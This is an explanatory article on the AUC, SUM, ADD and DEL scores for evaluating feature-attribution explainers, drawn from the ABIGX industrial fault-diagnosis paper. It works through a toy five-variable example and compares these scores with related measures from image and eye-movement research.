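# Scoring feature-attribution explanations with the AUC, SUM, ADD and DEL scores

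## What are the AUC, SUM, ADD and DEL scores?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each of a model's inputs, that measure how much each input contributed to a single prediction. If a model predicts a fault in a chemical plant from thirty sensors, the attribution has thirty numbers, and a large number means that sensor contributed a lot to the prediction. An explainer is a method that computes attributions. Researchers have proposed dozens of explainers, and different explainers often give different attributions for the same prediction, so anyone choosing between them needs a way to score the results.

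AUC, SUM, ADD and DEL are four scores for feature-attribution explanations. The names come from *ABIGX* (2023), a paper by Zhuo, Qian and colleagues on industrial fault diagnosis, though the tests are older. AUC and SUM measure how well an attribution agrees with a known cause. ADD and DEL measure how well it agrees with how the model's output changes when someone changes the inputs.

Three of the explainers in that paper are widely used for neural networks. The saliency map is the gradient of the model's output with respect to each input, which measures how fast the output would change if only that input moved slightly. Integrated Gradients (IG) accumulates these gradients along a path, normally a straight line, from a reference input (the baseline) to the input under study. Its attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends of the path. DeepLift also uses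 a reference input, but it compares each neuron's activation with its reference value and propagates the difference in output back through the network in one pass, instead of integrating along a path.

### Why attributions need scoring

Attributions have no ground truth to be checked against, which *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) lists among the main difficulties in evaluating explainers for images. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to two sources. First, a model with *d* inputs has *d* unknown importances but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many sets of importances fit equally well. Second, "importance" has no rigorous definition. Most people rely on the causal intuition that the prediction should get worse when an important feature is removed. But removing a feature also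 makes the input unusual in other ways, so it is hard to tell whether the output changed because the feature was missing or because the input was unusual.

Changing the baseline can change IG's attributions even when the model and prediction stay the same and the calculations are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, IG gives each input 1/2. With (1, 0) as the baseline, it gives the first input 0 and the second input 1, because the first input already equals 1 in the baseline and only the second changes.

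Switching explainers can matter just as much. For the one-input model $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where the curve is almost flat, the saliency map gives about 0.034, while IG from a baseline of 0 gives about 0.993, the model's entire output. Explainers also disagree outside toy cases. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six explainers on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). Some of that disagreement presumably comes from bad explainers and some from different baselines, and we can't separate the two using a score alone.

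### Faults in a plant

In the setting where the four names arose, a model watches the sensors of a plant and flags faults, and the explainer has to point out which sensors are responsible. The model may be a detector or a classifier. A fault detector learns only from fault-free records. It compresses each record and then rebuilds it, either with principal component analysis (PCA), which is linear, or with an autoencoder, a neural network that does the same job nonlinearly. A record that resembles the training data survives the round trip almost intact, while an abnormal one usually does not. The detector's squared prediction error (SPE) measures the damage:

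$$SPE(x) = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the reading of variable $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ is its rebuilt value. The detector reports a fault when the SPE exceeds a control limit, which engineers derive from the SPE values of normal data. Suppose three sensors read (4, 1, 2) and the detector rebuilds them as (1, 1, 1). The SPE is then 9 + 0 + 1 = 10.

Contribution plots, a long-established way to explain detectors, show each term of that sum separately. In the example, the terms are (9, 0, 1), so the first sensor contributes most of the sum.

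ABIGX, the explainer named in the 2023 paper's title, is a form of IG with a purpose-built baseline. Its search method comes from adversarial attacks, in which an attacker looks for a small change to an input that greatly changes the model's output. ABIGX uses this search to find a nearby version of the faulty record with as low an SPE as possible, then integrates gradients from that repaired record to the faulty one. Zhuo and colleagues prove that contribution plots are a special case of ABIGX for PCA detectors.

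A fault classifier learns from labelled examples and outputs a confidence for each type of fault. It doesn't reconstruct its input, so it has no SPE in the original sense. Zhuo and colleagues instead use the squared distance between the network's internal representation of a record and the average representation of normal records.

A normal sample is a fault-free record. In these experiments, IG uses it as the baseline, and the ADD and DEL tests use its readings as replacement values for whatever the tester removes.

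Most of the experiments use the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant long used as a benchmark in the field, with 33 variables and 14 types of fault. The known cause of each fault comes mainly from published descriptions of the process. For Fault 6, the loss of one feed stream, the causal variables are the measured flow of that stream and the valve that controls it. A second dataset contains images of semiconductor wafers, where the variables are pixels and the known cause is a region of the image.

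### What each score measures

The AUC score treats the attributions as the output of a classifier that identifies the known-cause variables. It is the area under that classifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and it equals 1 when every known-cause variable has a larger attribution than every other variable. The SUM score is the total attribution given to the known-cause variables. If the attributions are positive and add up to 1, SUM is the fraction of the total attribution that those variables receive.

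Unlike AUC and SUM, ADD and DEL require running the model again. For ADD, the tester starts with the normal sample and replaces its values with the faulty record's one variable at a time, largest attribution first, recording the model's output after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which should be large for a good attribution because the output rises early. DEL starts with the faulty record and swaps in the normal sample's values in the same order, so a good attribution should make the output fall early and leave little area under the curve. For a classifier, the output is its confidence in the fault. For a detector, it is the SPE, which Zhuo and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1.

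| Score | Compares the attribution with | Better when | General name |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | the known cause | higher | localisation test |
| SUM | the known cause | higher | localisation test |
| ADD | the model's output | higher | insertion test |
| DEL | the model's output | lower | deletion test |

The distinction between the known cause and the model's output matters because a model can be wrong, or right for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues describe a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the background. Compared with a human annotation of where the animal is, an attribution that highlights the dog would do well even though it misreports what the classifier used, and an accurate one that highlights the snow would fail. In a plant, the counterpart of the snow might be a sensor downstream of the fault, which reacts to the fault without having caused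 it.

### Where the scores come from

For the AUC score, Zhuo and colleagues cite *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), in which Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues evaluated explainers on photographs and retinal scans. They used human annotations as the ground truth and each pixel's attribution as a classifier score. They took the metric from a study by Bylinskii and colleagues of saliency models, which predict where people will look in a picture. The same score has therefore been computed against human gaze, human annotations of objects, and engineers' accounts of what went wrong in a plant. SUM closely resembles a metric used for images, the energy-based pointing game, which Wang and colleagues describe as the attribution inside an object's bounding box divided by the attribution in the whole image.

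For ADD and DEL the paper cites *XRAI*. Its test starts from a blurred photograph, sharpens regions in order of their attributed importance, and tracks the model's accuracy or its confidence in the original label. The score is the area under the curve of this measure against the amount of information restored, which is estimated from the size of the compressed image file. The test only restores content, so it is a precursor of ADD but has no counterpart to DEL. *RISE* (2018), by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, had included both kinds of test a year earlier, under the names insertion and deletion, but Zhuo and colleagues do not cite it.

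### What else the names mean

Zhuo and colleagues group AUC and SUM under "correctness" and ADD and DEL under "consistency". Both labels can be confusing, and *XRAI* does not use the term "consistency" for its test. The wording seems to have come through the Guided IG paper, which says that the *XRAI* test favours an attribution with better focus on "where the model is truly looking". Zhuo and colleagues define consistency with almost the same phrase.

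This property is usually called faithfulness, which Wang and colleagues define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's internal decision-making. Others call it correctness. *RISE* argues that a metric that depends on human judgement cannot establish an explanation's correctness, because a correct explanation is one that captures the network's own decision process. In this sense, ADD and DEL test correctness but AUC and SUM do not, although Zhuo and colleagues classify AUC and SUM as correctness metrics. The meaning of a claim that one explainer is "more correct" therefore depends on which definition it uses.

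"Consistency" has at least two other meanings. SHAP, a family of explainers built on Shapley values from game theory, has a consistency axiom, which Sarpong and Commey state as a condition on two models. If a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in the second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, then its attribution in the second model must be at least as large too. One proves that a method has this property without using test data. Quantus, a software library of metrics for explanations, has a consistency metric that measures how often inputs with the same explanation also get the same predicted label. Quantus lists this metric under robustness, AUC under localisation, and pixel-flipping, a close relative of DEL, under faithfulness.

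The name "ADD" is more confusing, because its other meaning is nearly the reverse. The ADD score of Zhuo and colleagues restores information in many steps. In the review by Wang and colleagues, "ADD" stands for average drop in deletion, a measure they credit to Jung and Oh that removes information in a single step. The tester masks the input once, dimming each feature in proportion to its attribution, and averages the relative fall in the predicted probability over many inputs.

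The AUC score refers only to the area under the ROC curve, where a large value is good. The name is ambiguous because ADD and DEL are also areas under curves, and *RISE* uses "AUC" for the area under its deletion curve, where a small value is good.

### A running example

A small invented case makes the four scores easier to follow. A plant has five variables. In the fault sample every variable reads 1, and in the normal sample every variable reads 0. The model's output is

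$$f(x) = 0.5x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.4x_3$$

so it is 1 on the fault sample and 0 on the normal sample, and variables 4 and 5 have no effect on it. Engineers have established that the fault began in variables 1 and 2. Three explainers, A, B and C, each give an attribution for the fault sample.

| | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Variable 4 | Variable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the known cause | yes | yes | no | no | no |
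| Fault sample | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal sample | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in the model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Explainer A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Explainer B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Explainer C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the engineers, variable 2 had a part in starting the fault and variable 3 did not, but the model gives variable 2 a weight of only 0.1 and variable 3 a weight of 0.4. Explainer A reproduces the model's weights. IG with the normal sample as its baseline would give the same attributions, because a linear model's gradient is constant along the path. Explainer B swaps the values for variables 2 and 3, and Explainer C assigns the whole output to variable 1. Each explainer's attributions add up to 1, the difference in output between the two samples, so checking the sum does not distinguish the explainers.

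## How do AUC and SUM compare an explanation with a known cause?

Both scores use only the feature attributions for one prediction and a yes-or-no label for whether each feature belongs to the known cause. Below, $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, $K$ is the set of known-cause features, $k$ is the number of features in $K$, and $n$ is the total number of features. In the running example, $n = 5$ and $K$ contains variables 1 and 2, so $k = 2$.

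### Building the AUC score

Pick a threshold and flag every feature whose attribution is at least that large. The true positive rate is the fraction of known-cause features that get a flag, and the false positive rate is the fraction of the other features that get one. With a very high threshold there are no flags and both rates are 0. As the threshold slides down, flags accumulate until both rates reach 1. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (vertical) against the false positive rate (horizontal) along the way. For Explainer A, with attributions (0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0, 0), the slide looks like this:

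| Threshold | Flagged variables | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1, 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0 | all | 1 | 1 |

The curve has height 1/2 over the first third of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest. The area under it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

There is an easier way to get the same number. Pair every known-cause feature with every other feature, and give a pair 1 point if the known-cause feature has the larger attribution, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. AUC is the average:

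$$AUC = \frac{1}{k(n-k)} \sum_{i \in K} \sum_{j \notin K} \left( [a_i > a_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}[a_i = a_j] \right)$$

Here a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The two methods agree because each feature outside $K$ moves the curve right by $1/(n-k)$, and the height of the curve at that point is the fraction of known-cause features ranked above that feature. So AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen known-cause feature outranks a randomly chosen other feature. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) interpret AUC the same way for maps that predict eye movements, as the chance that a map gives a higher value to a place in a picture that somebody looked at than to a place that nobody did.

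Explainer A ranks five of the six pairs correctly, but it places variable 3 above variable 2. Explainer C gives all its attribution to variable 1, so it ranks the three pairs containing variable 1 correctly and ties variable 2 with variables 3, 4 and 5. Each tie earns half a point, so explainer C scores 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75.

Explainers that produce many exact zeros produce many ties. If a program breaks C's ties by the order in which the variables are stored, C's AUC can be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.00. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics Farthest Neighbor Area Under Curve* (2020) calls the ROC computation problematic when many locations share a value, which often happens with networks whose output maps are nearly binary. Adding a little random noise breaks the ties but may also change the order of values that weren't tied.

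In a random ranking, a known-cause feature is as likely to land above another feature as below it. Each pair is then worth half a point on average, so the chance level is 0.5. A uniform attribution gets exactly 0.5 because all its pairs are ties. The chance level is the same for every $k$ and $n$, but the spread around it is not. For rankings without ties the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{12\,k\,(n-k)}}$$

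which is about 0.21 for Fault 6 of the Tennessee Eastman Process, with its 2 known-cause variables out of 33. In the running example, one random ranking in five scores 0.83 or better. A high AUC on a single record is therefore weak evidence when the known cause is small.

### Building SUM

With normalised attributions, SUM is a fraction:

$$SUM = \frac{\sum_{i \in K} a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i}$$

A uniform attribution gives each feature $1/n$ of the total, so the $k$ known-cause features get $k/n$. Shuffling any non-negative attribution at random gives them the same share on average, since every feature is equally likely to receive each value. The chance level of SUM is therefore $k/n$, which is 0.40 in the running example, 0.06 for Fault 6 and 0.09 for Fault 14, which has three known-cause variables. Unlike an AUC of 0.7, a SUM of 0.3 can't be judged without knowing how many features the known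 cause contains.

| | AUC | SUM |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Explainer B | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Explainer C | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Chance level | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A beats C on AUC and loses to it on SUM. C gives variable 2 nothing at all, which costs it nothing under SUM, because all of its attribution still lies on the known cause. Under AUC the same omission turns three wins into three ties. A's mistake, if it is one, is the 0.4 on variable 3. That takes away 40% of its SUM but only one of its six pairs. (B beats A on both scores even though A reproduces the model's weights and B does not, since neither score looks at the model.)

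Whether a score should penalise an attribution for missing part of the cause depends on the application. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, argue that it should not for images. A classifier may recognise an object from part of its surface, and measures that require full coverage, such as the overlap between a thresholded map and the object, would then favour an attribution that spreads too far. Their own measures only require most of the attribution to fall on the object. The argument seems weaker for an industrial plant, because an engineer who sees an attribution like C's for Fault 6 can't tell from it that there is a second variable to check.

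Zhuo and colleagues do not spell out their normalisation. If their definition of SUM is taken literally, doubling every attribution doubles the score. Explainers would also be hard to compare, because a saliency map measures change in output per unit of sensor reading, while IG's attributions are amounts of output. In an average over many records, those with a very large SPE would count for far more than the rest. The reported SUM values all lie between 0.028 and 0.541, within the 0 to 1 range of a fraction, so Zhuo and colleagues probably did normalise.

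### Negative attributions

A fraction of the total is straightforward only when no attribution is negative. IG and DeepLift can both produce negative values, which mean that a feature lowered the output. Suppose an explainer gives (0.7, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0) in the running example. There are at least four ways to proceed:

| Treatment | Values scored | SUM | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 0.7, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
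| Absolute values | 0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Set negatives to zero | 0.7, 0, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Rescale to run from 0 to 1 | 1, 0, 0.67, 0.33, 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Taking absolute values raises the AUC of the same attribution from chance level to 0.83, because variable 2 then counts as a cause the explainer found rather than one it gave the wrong sign. Absolute values are suitable for finding which variables matter to the output in either direction, and signed or positive-only values for finding which variables pushed it towards "fault". Rescaling the values to the range from 0 to 1 keeps their ranking but adds a constant to each one, which always pulls SUM towards $k/n$.

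Signed SUM has a worse problem, because positive and negative scores can cancel and push the "fraction" on the true cause above 1. A toy model in the ABIGX paper illustrates this. Zhuo and colleagues consider a linear classifier for $N$ fault types, each of which disturbs one variable. They prove that the best weights for a given fault are $N/(2N-1)$ on its own variable and $-1/(2N-1)$ on the variable of each other fault, because the classifier must also distinguish the faults. A saliency map reproduces these weights. With 14 faults, it gives the true cause 14/27 and 13 other variables −1/27 each. SUM is then 14/27, or 0.52, if it uses absolute values, and 1 if negatives are set to zero. If the signs are kept, the total is only 1/27, so SUM is 14. The AUC is 1 in all three cases.

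Zhuo and colleagues call this leakage onto the variables of other faults "fault class smearing". They measure it by dividing the absolute attribution on the irrelevant variables by that on the cause. This ratio equals $(1 - SUM)/SUM$, so their theorems about smearing also apply to SUM. For IG with the average normal record as its baseline, the ratio shrinks as the fault grows relative to the noise. With 14 faults and a fault three times the standard deviation of the noise, the ratio is about 0.25, which corresponds to a SUM of about 0.80. The theorems use absolute values, but the paper's plots of sensor contributions show signed ones, so it is unclear which convention the experiments follow. The paper's contribution plots for detectors would score the same under the first three treatments in the table because they consist of squares, but IG might not.

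Each pixel in a colour image has three attributions, which must be combined into one. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to do this. They tried ten ways, including summing the channels and taking absolute values, and reported the best result for each explainer and each measure. This treats the explainers equally, but a user who has to choose one rule in advance may not get results as good.

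Another option is to score the two signs separately. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built an image classifier by hand so that they could work out which pixels raise its output and which lower it. Two explainers, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, reached a precision of 0.70 on the pixels that raise the output, but only 0.44 and 0.47 respectively on those that lower it. A single score over absolute values would have hidden that gap. *CAR-MIL* (2026), which concerns models that examine microscope slides patch by patch, computes one score for evidence in favour of a class and another, with the attributions negated, for evidence against it, then averages the two.

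### What a ranking leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the attributions, so a change that preserves the order doesn't affect it but can change SUM considerably. For example, cubing A's attributions gives (0.125, 0.001, 0.064, 0, 0). Its AUC is still 0.83, but its SUM rises from 0.60 to 0.126/0.190, or 0.66. Cubing adds no information about the plant, but it raises SUM because it increases the largest value's share of the total, and here that value belongs to the known cause. An explainer with naturally peaked attributions has the same advantage on SUM over one with flatter attributions when its top feature is right, and a matching disadvantage when it is wrong.

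Because AUC depends only on how the pixels rank, it can be perfect even when most of the attribution lies on the wrong pixels. For example, an attribution might give the value 1 to each of the 10 known-cause pixels in a 1,000-pixel picture and 0.1 to each of the other 990. Every known-cause pixel outranks every other pixel, so AUC is 1.00. But more than 90% of the attribution lies outside the known cause, so SUM is only 0.09.

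Bylinskii and colleagues found the same behaviour in maps that predict where people look. Their test set had 300 photographs and the eye movements of 39 people who viewed each one for two seconds. Low values in places where nobody looked barely affected AUC, but high values there lowered it more, because they ranked those places above many that people did look at.

They also scored some simple reference maps. The table below shows the maps' AUC results next to their results on two alternative scores. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages it over the places where people looked. CC is the ordinary correlation between the map and a blurred map of those places.

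| Map | AUC | NSS | CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit for unlimited observers | 0.92 | 3.29 | 1.00 |
| One person's eye movements | 0.80 | 1.65 | 0.53 |
| A blob in the centre of the picture | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Eye movements from a different picture | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Uniform map | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A centred blob that ignores the picture scores 0.78 on AUC, almost as high as a real person, because photographers put their subjects in the middle and viewers tend to look there. NSS and CC separate the blob from the person much more clearly, and Bylinskii and colleagues recommend one of these two for benchmarks like theirs. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) reports that some models raised their AUC considerably just by weighting their maps towards the centre or cutting off the borders.

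One remedy is the shuffled AUC, which compares the places where people looked in this picture with those where they looked in other pictures. This reduces the central blob's score to 0.51, but it also lowers the score of a map that is right to highlight the centre. Something similar could presumably happen in a plant if a few variables are the known cause of many different faults and an explainer ranks them first every time.

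### AUC with human annotations

The Guided IG paper scores Guided IG against human annotations. Guided IG is a version of IG that leaves the straight path between baseline and input, moving the pixels with the smallest gradients first to avoid regions where the gradients are large and noisy. Kapishnikov and colleagues used roughly 4,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three classifiers, 5,000 photographs from Open Images, and 165 retinal scans for a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They kept only photographs whose annotated class was among the model's top five predictions.

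They also scored a plain edge detector, which gives each pixel its average difference in brightness from its eight neighbours. An edge detector never consults the model, so it explains nothing about it. These are some of their AUC results, with a black image as the baseline wherever an explainer needs one:

| Method | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
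| Saliency map | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |

(Guided IG here uses 20 "anchors", points at which its path returns to the straight line. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer of the network.)

On Open Images the edge detector scores higher than the saliency map, IG and Grad-CAM. Those three may still explain the model well, because the annotations mark objects, and objects have edges whether or not the model uses them. But 0.5 is too low a baseline for these photographs, since a filter that ignores the model can reach an AUC of 0.6.

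The last row shows the effect of SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions over several noisy copies of the image. It raises IG's AUC from 0.655 to 0.773 on ImageNet but lowers it from 0.833 to 0.637 on the retinal scans. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser attributions may suit the scans better, which fits the pairwise formula. An annotated object in a photograph is a large solid region, and any pixel in it with a low attribution ranks below more of the pixels outside, so filling in the region raises the AUC. Signs of eye disease can be tiny, and blurring spreads attribution from them onto their surroundings. In comparisons like this, AUC therefore partly measures whether the attribution has the same texture as the annotation.

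### Few causes among many features

AUC can also be high when the top of the ranking is entirely wrong. In the earlier picture with 1,000 pixels, an explainer might rank the 10 known-cause pixels in places 51 to 60. Each would then rank below 50 of the 990 other pixels and above 940, so AUC would be 940/990, or about 0.95, even though none of the 50 most highlighted pixels is a known-cause pixel.

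The cause is the denominator of the false positive rate. Fifty false alarms are only 5% of 990. Precision has a different denominator: it is the fraction of flagged features that belong to the known cause. After 51 flags it is 1/51, and after 60 flags it is 10/60. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and average precision summarises the curve of precision against recall:

$$AP = \sum_t (R_t - R_{t-1})\,P_t$$

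where $P_t$ and $R_t$ are the precision and recall at the $t$-th threshold, counting down from the highest. In the example this is the mean of 1/51, 2/52 and so on up to 10/60, which is about 0.10. Average precision is a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, which papers call AUC-PR, PR-AUC or AUPRC.

The effect also occurs with far fewer than a thousand features. If an explainer ranks the two known-cause variables of Fault 6 fourth and fifth out of 33, its AUC is 0.90 and its average precision is 0.33. Either number is defensible, depending on how the explanation is used. An engineer with a list to work through may accept three false leads before the right sensor, and 0.90 then gives the better impression. But the explanation fails an operator who looks at only the top three sensors.

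In *GRAPHITE* (2025), a study of breast cancer tissue images, Grad-CAM scores 0.86 on the area under the ROC curve and 0.55 on the area under the precision-recall curve. The choice of curve can therefore considerably alter a reader's impression of the same explainer. The gap of 0.31 is not in itself a loss of quality, because the two scores have different chance levels.

For a uniform attribution, precision-recall measures give $k/n$, the same chance level as SUM, and a random ranking of many features comes close to it. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, correct for this with

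$$AUC\text{-}PR' = \frac{AUC\text{-}PR - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1. They generated time series of 150 points with a telltale pattern at a known position. In some of their datasets the pattern covered 30 points in one class and 60 in the other. Without the correction, a random explainer would get about 0.2 on the first class and 0.4 on the second, and would seem to explain one class twice as well as the other. With the correction, the class with the longer or stronger pattern still scored higher in seven of eight datasets, so different chance levels can't account for that difference. In the 1,000-pixel example, the corrected score is about 0.09. The same formula works for SUM, where it would turn the 0.60, 0.90 and 1.00 of Explainers A, B and C into 0.33, 0.83 and 1.00.

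Recent papers often use precision-recall measures instead of the ROC version when the known cause is small. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses the area under the precision-recall curve as its main measure of whether a language model's token attributions pick out the words of the correct answer from a longer passage. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses the same measure to compare baselines for medical images, with outlines of the relevant regions as the known cause. Baer's (2026) *xaitimesynth*, a software package for time series with built-in known causes, still provides the ROC version alongside the precision-recall version and can correct either for the size of the known cause.

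### Relatives of SUM

Researchers working on images have invented SUM more than once. *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced it as the energy-based pointing game, a refinement of the pointing game, which tests only whether the most highlighted pixel lies inside the box around the target object. Arras and colleagues use exact outlines instead of boxes and call the share of attribution inside the object "relevance mass accuracy". Brandt and colleagues treat the two as the same measure, and the normalised SUM score is also the same when attributions are non-negative.

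The choice of box or outline still matters because it changes the chance level. A uniform map scores the fraction of the picture that the box covers. *Score-CAM* reports that more than 60% of its own maps' energy falls inside the box. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) rescales maps to run from 0 to 1 and gets 51% for the same explainer on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, with five other explainers between 48% and 52%. The two studies may differ in more than the rescaling, so the cause of the gap is unclear. A lead of one percentage point is hard to interpret without knowing how large the boxes were.

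Medical studies often report the fraction of attribution that falls outside the known cause. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* calls this fraction, which equals 1 − SUM, the false positive attribution rate. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) computes the fraction of absolute attribution outside the patient's body in X-ray images. This test assumes less than SUM, since it relies only on the empty background being irrelevant and doesn't require knowing where the disease is.

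SUM can be low because the strongest attributions are in the wrong place or because a faint haze of attribution covers every feature, and you can't tell which from SUM alone. This is presumably why some papers report a second measure that looks only at the top of the ranking. Relevance rank accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, is the fraction of the $k$ features with the largest attributions that belong to the known cause. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) similarly reports precision for both the most salient pixels and the whole map. For the haze of 0.1 described earlier, SUM is 0.09 but relevance rank accuracy is 1, which shows that the strongest attributions are in the right place and that the haze is what lowers SUM.

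NSS, the measure from eye-movement research, also has a place among explainers. Baer's package includes it under the name "normalized attribution correspondence". For attributions that add up to 1 and have standard deviation $\sigma$, it is closely related to SUM:

$$NSS = \frac{SUM - k/n}{k\,\sigma}$$

The numerator is the amount by which SUM exceeds its chance level. The denominator grows as the attribution becomes more concentrated, so an explainer can't gain merely by piling everything onto one feature. The running example shows what difference that makes:

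| Measure | Explainer A | Explainer B | Explainer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average precision | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| SUM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 or 1.00 |
| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit |
| NSS | 0.48 | 1.19 | 0.75 |

C has two values for relevance rank accuracy because four of its attributions tie for second place. From best to worst, the order is B, A, C on AUC; C, B, A on SUM; and B, C, A on NSS. The known cause and the attributions are the same throughout, but the order changes because the measures differ in how heavily they penalize a missed cause and attribution in the wrong place.

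## When is a known cause a fair standard for an explanation?

A faithful attribution scores well on AUC and SUM only if the model relies on the true cause. In the running example, Explainer A loses marks on both scores for correctly reporting the model's weight on variable 3. If a model used only variable 3, an accurate attribution would have a SUM of 0 and an AUC of 0.33, while an attribution that wrongly split the credit equally between variables 1 and 2 would get full marks on both.

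Researchers call agreement with what people expect "plausibility", to distinguish it from faithfulness. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) compared explainers' maps with where people looked in 50 photographs. The correlation was 0.35 for a centred blob like the one in the eye-movement tests described earlier, 0.28 for Grad-CAM and 0.19 for IG.

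Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that which kind of agreement matters depends on the use. Their two examples are credit risk and biological discovery. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the lender's model responded to, even if it has nothing to do with repaying debts. A biologist wants to know which genes matter, and the model is only a means of finding out. A plant operator looking for the broken part is more like the biologist, while an engineer deciding whether to trust the fault classifier is more like the loan applicant.

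### Fault class smearing

In fault class smearing, where attribution leaks onto the variables of other faults, the two standards give different results even though the model is as good as it can be. Zhuo and colleagues analyse it with a toy data set in which normal readings are Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and fault $y$ shifts the mean of variable $y$ alone to $f$.

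A linear classifier computes a score for each class, and the best weights for a class point from the average of all classes towards the average of that class. Each fault variable has an average of $f/(N+1)$ over the $N$ faults and the normal class. Under fault $y$, variable $y$ is $fN/(N+1)$ above its overall average, and each of the other fault variables is $f/(N+1)$ below its own. Scaling the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1 gives $N/(2N-1)$ for variable $y$, $-1/(2N-1)$ for each of the other fault variables, and zero for any variable that causes no fault, as stated earlier.

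For a saliency map, which copies these weights, the smearing ratio of irrelevant to relevant attribution is $(N-1)/N$. IG multiplies each weight by the variable's distance from the baseline. With the average normal record as the baseline, that distance averages $f$ for the faulty variable but only $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the average size of the noise, for the others. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{N-1}{N} \cdot \frac{\sigma}{f} \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

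With 14 faults and $f = 5\sigma$, the ratio is 0.93 for the saliency map (a SUM of 0.52) and 0.15 for IG (a SUM of 0.87).

Zhuo and colleagues also try to prove that ABIGX smears less than IG here, but their proof appears to contain a mistake. It gives the noise in every variable the same positive value, so some of the noise cancels. For 14 faults and $f = 5\sigma$, the formula then gives about −0.01, which is impossible for a ratio of absolute amounts. If the noise has random signs, the same calculation gives about 0.16, slightly worse than IG. The proof also repairs the faulty record with only a single gradient step. If the repair continues to its minimum, it reaches the average normal record on all the fault variables, and ABIGX and IG give the same attributions. None of this affects the paper's experiments, which use neural networks.

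Zhuo and colleagues hold that smearing is an error because an explanation in fault diagnosis should show engineers why the model classified a record as faulty rather than normal. They leave out the separate question of why it predicted Fault 6 rather than Fault 7. In their example, IG's path from a normal sample to a real Fault 6 record crosses a region where the classifier's confidence in other faults rises sharply. The gradient there is almost unrelated to the control valve XMV(3), one of the two known causes. They argue that ABIGX's path is more likely to avoid such regions.

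However, the classifier does respond to the variables of other faults. If the reading on variable 7 goes up, the score for Fault 6 goes down, so a saliency map that showed zero for variable 7 would be wrong. An engineer who wants to know when the classifier might confuse two faults needs to see this effect.

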